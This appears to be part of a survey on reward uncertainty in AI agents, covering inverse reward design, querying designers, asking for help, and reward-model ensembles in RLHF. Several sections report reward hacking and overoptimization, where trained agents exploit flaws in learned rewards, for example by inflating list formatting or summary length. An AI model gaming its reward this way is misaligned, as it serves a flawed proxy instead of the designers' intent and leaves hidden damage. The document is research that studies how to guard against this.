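Ratner and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary reward design in two studies, in which people set the weights with sliders. Thirty people designed rewards for five grid maps, and another 60 did so for a simulated seven-joint robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Averaged over both studies, people needed 51.4% less time when they wrote separate rewards. Regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behavior, was also 69.8% lower in new environments.

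Part of this improvement could have come from treating rewards as evidence rather than from writing them separately. To check, the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single rewards that people had written for all environments at once. Separate rewards still led to less regret.

In further studies with grid maps, the approach had the clearest advantage when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five, people had to balance every terrain in every map anyway, and with only two, the choice was easy with either method. Separate rewards saved a significant amount of time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

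In all these studies, participants saw the correct path and had to find weights that produced it. This gave the researchers a known answer to compare against, but it also meant that nobody could forget to protect the vase. The results show that people find it easier to balance known concerns in one environment at a time. They don't show that people overlook fewer concerns this way.

### Choosing between reward functions

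A designer's final reward shows which behavior she considers best in training, but not how she ranks the rest. Mindermann and colleagues have the agent ask her to choose from a small set of reward functions, based on the behavior each one produces. In their example, the agent doesn't know whether the designer, Alice, minds overnight flights. It offers her one reward that selects a $6 overnight flight and another that selects an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the one she most wants, but when she chooses the reward that selects the daytime flight, the agent learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

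The agent picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | intended reward)]

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the agent already knew the intended reward. A question that Alice would answer at random therefore has no value, even though the agent can't predict her answer.

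Suppose the agent asks Alice to choose between a reward that sends the robot through the vase and one that sends it around. While the agent considers penalties of 0 and 10 equally likely, it expects to gain 0.72 bits from her answer, where 1 bit would settle which penalty is right. Once it has misread Alice's oversight and lowered the probability of the 10 penalty to 0.04%, it expects to gain at most 0.005 bits from the same question, so it will almost certainly ask about something else. Mindermann and colleagues' agent avoids this problem by starting with questions instead of a finished reward.

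The experiments used two simulations with 20 features each. In one, the agent chose among 100 flights, and in the other it moved around a 10-by-10 grid with hot objects to approach and cold ones to avoid. A program that knew the intended reward answered the questions, with some random errors. The agent asked about one training environment, then planned with its average weights in 100 others. After as few as five questions, offering a few rewards at a time led to less regret than full inverse reward design, even when the questions were chosen at random. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results substantially.

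The agent can also fix most of the weights and ask Alice to set the remaining ones with sliders. This worked well even when she could adjust only one weight at a time. The agent could use her choices about weighted sums, which are easy to understand, to learn a more complex reward with hundreds of terms for pairs of features.

When the agent asks in this way, it no longer depends on a single finished reward, can consider more complicated rewards, and needs less planning. Mindermann and colleagues typically sampled 100 rewards for the agent to ask about and calculated in advance the behavior each would produce, so the agent didn't have to plan again between questions. Slider questions required more computation, at most a few seconds each.

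Like ordinary inverse reward design, the method can't find the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as lava. Mindermann and colleagues left tests with real designers to future work, but they expect people to choose more accurately from a few rewards than from a very large set.

### Finding environments where the reward fails

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan have the agent propose environments instead of rewards. The designer first writes a reward for a few environments, and the agent uses it to infer a posterior over the true reward. The agent then samples other environments from a large collection, estimates how much a reward designed for each one would reduce its uncertainty, and shows her the most informative one. She either revises her reward to work there too or writes a separate one for that environment, and the process repeats.

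The method relaxes the assumption that the designer has already chosen representative training environments, and it can expose a mistake before the agent goes into use.

He and Dragan tested it on a simulated car that had to move into the left lane past other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the environments the agent chose led to less regret than random environments or those that looked most difficult. Some of the most useful environments were fairly empty, such as a road with only two other cars where the current reward caused a crash.

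The researchers also asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to design rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the experts' exact intended rewards, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as collisions and driving off the road. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations when the agent had chosen the environments. Some of these environments revealed near misses that broke none of the rules, so searching only for rule violations would not have found them.

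Designers often add features as they go, and He and Dragan explain how the robot can handle this. When Alice adds a feature for broken vases, the robot recalculates its posterior from all the rewards she has written, including those from before the feature existed. If one of those earlier rewards sent the robot through a vase, He and Dragan's formula still counts it as evidence that she doesn't mind broken vases. Suppose she writes a new reward for the same room that sends the robot around the vase. In the earlier example, this raises the probability of the 10-point penalty only from 0.04% to 0.3%, and she would have to make four such corrections before the probability exceeded 50%. Letting her withdraw the old reward would be better.

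The search also requires more planning. The agent must work out the best behavior for every sampled reward in every environment it might propose, so 500 rewards and 100 environments require 50,000 plans in each round. He and Dragan reduced the time by calculating many plans together, which isn't possible for every kind of agent. The collection of environments also has to resemble those the agent will meet in use, because the agent can't propose an environment with lava if the collection doesn't contain one.

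### Asking about environments met in use

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the agent keep asking the designer questions after it has started work. The agent stores the environments it encounters until it has a batch of, say, five. It then chooses one set of reward functions to show the designer, who picks the best one for each environment in the batch. The agent updates its posterior after every answer and carries it over to the next batch. Meanwhile, it plans cautiously, using either the worst case for each state or a penalty for variance.

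Liampas compared this method with questions about a single training environment, using a 12-by-12 grid and simulated answers. The table shows how much feedback the agent needed:

| Method | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training environment | about 50 | about 50 | Close to the intended reward |
| Batches of 5, five questions per batch | 6 | 30 | Intended reward found |
| Batches of 5, one question per batch | 3 | 15 | Intended reward found |
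| Batches of 10, three questions per batch | 1 | 10 | Intended reward found |

The designer has to answer separately for each environment, so one question about ten environments takes ten answers. Liampas also tried asking for one answer per batch, but the agent remained uncertain, because a reward that works best in one environment may do badly in another.

In another test, every new batch included features that had been absent before. The agent needed about 40 answers to reach the best possible performance. Early on, when it was still very uncertain, the reward from its cautious plans varied about half as much as the reward from plans that maximized the average, but caution also reduced performance considerably. Liampas describes "blindness to success", in which the robot stays near the start because reaching the goal seems too risky.

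This method relaxes the requirement that every relevant feature be present before the agent is deployed. But in the simulations, the agent's feature list already had a place for everything it would meet later, and the designer immediately knew the right weight for each new feature. In practice, a robot may not distinguish a new hazard from familiar terrain, and its designer may still forget the vase. Until the designer has answered questions about a hazard, only cautious planning keeps the robot away from it.

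### When to ask instead of avoiding

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be essential, partly because a robot that only avoids unfamiliar things also misses the pot of gold. In the earlier example with three equally likely lava weights, crossing the lava scores −2 on average and the detour always scores −7. If the robot asks Alice about lava before choosing, it scores −7, −2 or 8, an average of about −0.3 before any deduction for asking. Asking therefore raises the average score by up to 1.7 points for a robot that would otherwise cross, and by up to 6.7 points for one that would otherwise take the detour.

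A planner that considers only the worst case would still not ask. In its worst case, lava is harmful, so the robot takes the detour whether or not it asks, and asking only loses it points. Minimizing worst-case regret gives the planner a reason to ask, because always taking the detour can lose 15 points compared with the best choice, while asking can lose only the points deducted for the question.

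*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment. In the paper's example, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't find out which is which without risking permanent harm. In its model, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what she would do in the current state.

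The agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike those it has seen before and otherwise relies on what it has learned. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average reward the agent loses per step, compared with the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks can both approach zero over time. The agent needs neither a written reward nor a model of how designers make mistakes.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions needed to describe a state increases. With n dimensions, the bound on total regret after T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the bound on average regret per step therefore takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

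The proof also relies on a measure of how similar two states are. If this measure places lava close to dirt, the agent may not ask about the lava. The agent's performance is also compared with the mentor's, so if the mentor would walk through the vase, the standard allows the agent to break it too.

Whether an agent should ask a question also depends on what happens if it guesses wrong. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has an assistant compare the expected net value of asking with that of acting. The assistant has more reason to ask when its action is final, while acting at once may be better if the user can easily correct it afterwards. This approach succeeded more often and asked fewer questions than the alternatives tested, including one that chose questions by information gain alone. However, users can correct a side effect only if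 they notice the damage and can undo it.

Recent studies also measure what questions cost people. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives language-model agents a limited budget of interruptions and scores their work as

U = R − λA

where R is the task reward and A the cost to the user's attention. A increases with every question and includes surcharges for questions that aren't useful enough or are hard to read. λ is the amount of reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of this cost. In the lava example, suppose that a question has a cost of 1 and λ is 2. Asking then averages −2.3, slightly worse than crossing but much better than the detour. An averaging robot should no longer ask, while a robot that would otherwise avoid the lava still should.

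Asking is a greater burden when many agents depend on the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent can look for the missing information itself, which leaves her free to help with other tasks but takes time the agent could spend on other work. It can also continue with independent work while it waits for her answer. For example, a robot with several deliveries could complete those on dirt before it needs to know about lava.

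Language models can adjust to a description of how valuable the user's time is without a formal calculation. *LHAW* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 tasks with different descriptions of the user. One described a busy executive and told the model to interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure, and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The improvement per question was larger when the user's time was more valuable. But such an instruction leaves the model to decide which details are minor, and damage to another team's files can easily seem minor if it doesn't affect the task.

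## Uncertainty in rewards learned from preferences

An agent can't ask a person about every doubtful action, so it must usually rely on the human judgments it already has. An ordinary reward model doesn't show which of its scores are guesses. An agent can instead treat human comparisons as evidence about the intended reward, as inverse reward design treats a written reward. It keeps many reward models that fit the comparisons and prefers behavior that scores acceptably under all of them.

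### Comparisons as evidence

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, applied Bayes' rule to comparisons between recorded games. If a judge preferred game τⱼ to game τᵢ in each pair, the posterior for the reward weights w is

P(w | judgments) ∝ P(w) · Π exp(wᵀΦ(τⱼ)) / [exp(wᵀΦ(τᵢ)) + exp(wᵀΦ(τⱼ))]

Here Φ(τ) is the sum of the features of every state in a game, and the product is over all the pairs. Each factor is the probability that the judge would make the observed choice if w were the intended weights. If the comparisons give no information about a weight, such as the one for a broken aquarium, that weight stays as uncertain as it was under the prior.

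Unlike inverse reward design, Brown and colleagues' method requires no planning, because each comparison has only two options and the agent already has recordings of both. With 66 comparisons, the method drew 100,000 candidate rewards in about five minutes on a laptop. A Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours of training for each candidate.

The method is also fast because a neural network learns 64 features from the game's images beforehand, partly by predicting the next image and the player's actions. The researchers then freeze the network, so only the weights on those features remain uncertain.

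They used the posterior to evaluate several agents in two Atari games. For each agent, they calculated the average predicted reward and the 5th percentile, which the agent exceeds under 95% of the candidate rewards.

| Game | Agent | Average prediction | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best of four partly trained agents | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
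| Breakout | Best of four partly trained agents | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout | Never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, an agent that does nothing survives until the emulator stops, so a reward that gives a few points for every moment of play gives it a huge total. The agent therefore ranks first by average predicted total and last by the 5th percentile of the predictions.

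In Breakout, however, the best agent had the lowest 5th percentile, below that of the agent that never released the ball. The best game in the comparisons scored only 32, so the judgments contained no evidence that hitting the upper rows of bricks was good. A cautious agent would have avoided those bricks for the same reason that Alice's robot avoids a pot of gold. Brown and colleagues then added one game by each of these two agents to the ranking. The 5th percentile rose to 289.1 for the agent that played well and fell to −13.5 for the one that never released the ball.

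They caution that such bounds are safe only if the learned features are good, the sampling works and the preferences are accurate. They leave open how to detect that a relevant feature is missing.

### Risk-averse training

Brown and colleagues used the 5th percentile to check agents after training. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, built caution into the training itself. Their agent maximizes

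λ · (average over all candidate rewards) + (1 − λ) · (average over the worst cases)

The designer chooses λ and the share of cases that count as the worst. The same formula works whether the candidate rewards come from comparisons, demonstrations or inverse reward design.

One experiment comes close to testing a novel side effect. A simulated arm had to reach a target on a table, and part of the table was a region of unknown value, where the arm might, for example, break something. The agent learned from five comparisons of demonstrations in which the arm never entered this region. In the test, the region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The table gives averages for runs of 200 steps:

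| Reward used for training | Steps in the unknown region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| The single best-fitting reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| The average of the posterior | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| The posterior with risk aversion | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The last two agents used the same method to infer the posterior, so the difference between them reflects risk aversion. The Lavaland experiments had no such comparison. The size of the difference is uncertain because results varied widely between runs and the researchers trained each kind of agent only three times. The agent also had a feature that marked the unknown region, so it didn't have to recognize the hazard itself.

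### Five reward models and three paths

Drawing thousands of samples is practical for the weights on a few dozen fixed features, but not for all the parameters of a large neural network. Designers can instead train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance.

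Suppose that five models score three paths for a robot, and that λ is 0.1:

| Path | Scores from the five models | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and safe | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar terrain | 4, 1, −6, 3, 2 | 0.8 | −6 | −0.46 |
| Hidden damage | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot choosing between the first two paths would take the unfamiliar terrain if it maximized the average score, but the safe path if it maximized the lowest score or penalized variance. The variance for the unfamiliar terrain is 12.56, so the robot would reject it for any λ above about 0.024.

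On the third path, the robot breaks something that the judges never saw. All five models learned from the same uninformed judgments, so they all score the path at 2, and the robot takes it whichever rule it uses. Disagreement among the models can reveal a novel side effect, because the judgments don't determine its score, but not an unobserved one, because the judgments lead every model to the same wrong score.

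Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

r̃ = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

E is the average over the models, and a smaller β means more caution. The formula gives the average score when β is very large and approaches the lowest score as β approaches zero. In between, it gives roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. The unfamiliar path scores about 0.09 with β = 10 and −4.4 with β = 1, so the robot rejects it in both cases. The path with hidden damage scores 2 for every β.

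An ensemble also needs a common zero point, much as worst-case planning needs a reference point. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a model fits them equally well if it adds 10 to every score. If the third model does this, it scores the unfamiliar path at 4 and the safe path at 10.5. The lowest score for the unfamiliar path rises to 1, while the lowest for the safe path is still 0.5, so the robot takes the unfamiliar path even though the third model still rates it 6.5 points worse. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

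### Early tests with language models

In 2018, Leike and colleagues suggested that an agent could switch to risk-averse decisions when its reward model was uncertain. They also warned that the uncertainty estimates of the time weren't good enough for unfamiliar situations.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built several reward models from copies of one pretrained language model. They gave each copy a new final layer and trained it on a random half of the human comparisons between summaries. Disagreement between the copies predicted their errors poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. Using disagreement to choose which summaries people should compare next worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model.

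Coste and colleagues had more success a year later. They studied overoptimization, in which further training raises the learned reward while the true reward falls. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained five smaller reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

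In the first experiment, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the ensemble picked the best. Ensembles improved the true score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the lowest score in the ensemble or the variance penalty prevented overoptimization in both cases, but averaging did not when the labels were noisy.

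In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model prevented it completely. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly lowered performance.

This design could not include hidden damage. The large model supplied both the judgments and the true reward, so its judgments could reflect everything that affected that reward. In addition, the reversed labels were random errors, which affect the five models less uniformly than a blind spot shared by all the judges.

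Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgments for two of their three tasks and reached a more mixed conclusion. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained each one five times as a reward model. For summaries of forum posts, they used the scores to choose the best of several candidates. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original system in these percentages of cases:

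| Reward model | Preferred to the original system |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from separate pretraining runs | 90.0% |

These results are for averaged scores. Using the lowest score generally worked less well than the other rules the researchers tested.

Even the models with separate pretraining shared errors. In the human comparisons for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used a list format. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so none of the rules for combining scores could have prevented them.

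### Why models agree about the unfamiliar

Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected outcomes but underestimate it far from the training data. Training an agent can push it into regions where all the models in the ensemble extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

In the earlier example, a reward model extrapolated linearly from the learned preference for speed and gave a running robot 10 extra points. Five such models might give it between 9.6 and 10.4, so even the lowest estimate outweighs the penalty for four broken vases. The estimates are close because the models use the same kind of network and no judge has seen a robot run through a living room.

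The five models can also agree because training never changed the weight for breaking an aquarium. If their weights started between −0.05 and +0.05, the lowest score subtracts only 0.05 points, too little to protect the aquarium. A posterior with a wide prior would still include much larger penalties. In Javed and colleagues' experiment with the arm, the candidate weights for the unknown region ranged from −1 to +1, the widest range their scale allowed.

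Whether different random seeds create enough variety seems to depend on what the models share. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that different seeds were enough to produce diverse reward functions, perhaps because the networks did not share a pretrained model. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes an ensemble of ten reward models that share a frozen language model and differ only in their final layers, which reduces storage from about 90 gigabytes to 9. But if the shared network represents a broken aquarium and an intact one identically, each of the ten models must give both the same score.

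Separate pretraining gives the models different internal features, so they are more likely to extrapolate differently. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two of their reward models with different pretraining chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Gleave and Irving expect a trade-off, because staying close to one good pretrained model reduces the number of comparisons needed but also the variety among models. They suggest that several smaller pretrained models might estimate uncertainty better than one large one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports a compromise from earlier work that uses fewer resources, in which each reward model gets its own small set of adjustments throughout a shared network. This reduced reward hacking more than separate final layers did.

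This variety doesn't help with hidden damage, because the models still learn from judges who didn't see it. Giving the judges different information can help. Suppose one of the five models learns from people who inspected the room afterwards, and it scores the damaging path at −4 while the others still give it 2. The average is 0.8, so a robot that uses the average still prefers this path to the safe one, which scores 0.5. A robot that uses the lowest score rejects it. However, the designer has to arrange the inspection, and using the lowest score also lets a mistaken model veto a path.

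### Recent methods and what they measure

Researchers have recently looked for signs of uncertainty other than disagreement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common way to adjust rewards for caution, r̂ − λs, where r̂ is the predicted reward, s is an uncertainty score and λ sets the degree of caution. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), s is higher for answers unlike those the reward model normally handles, and the system picks the candidate answer with the highest adjusted reward.

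*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures unfamiliarity as a distance from the data used to fine-tune the language model before reinforcement learning. With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from a reference value, so if the standard deviation in the data is 0.1, an answer that differs from the reference by 1 has a distance of 10. Such a measure could flag a broken aquarium even when five reward models give it similar scores, if the network's features reflect the breakage. It would not flag hidden damage that was common in the data, because that damage is familiar.

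Other methods adjust how strongly each reward affects training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates how reliable each score is and adjusts its influence accordingly. It reports less reward hacking on three collections of rated answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward when the agent's value estimates disagree with each other or when the human raters do. In small grids and simulated robot tasks, with programs in place of human raters, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that the reward can be far wrong only where there is disagreement. Hidden damage violates that assumption, because the raters can all approve of the damaging path and the value estimates can all agree.

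*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) instead adds a bonus for disagreement, which leads the agent into situations where the reward model is uncertain. In a simulator, this could make the agent break an aquarium early, while people are still comparing clips, but in a real living room the bonus would encourage actual damage.

The language-model studies mostly measure the quality of written answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about damage to an agent's surroundings. Singha counts safety violations, and Javed and colleagues count steps in a region that might be harmful, but neither study tests for damage that the judges missed.

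*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) measures recognition of danger more directly. Its method generates hypothetical behavior and asks a person to label it. In one experiment, the resulting reward model classified every unsafe state in the test data as unsafe, although the agent had not visited any during training. Reward models that learned only from states the agent had visited failed to identify these dangers, and their agents often crashed when deployed. For a robot to learn about aquariums this way, the generator would have to produce a scene with a broken aquarium, and the person would have to notice the damage.
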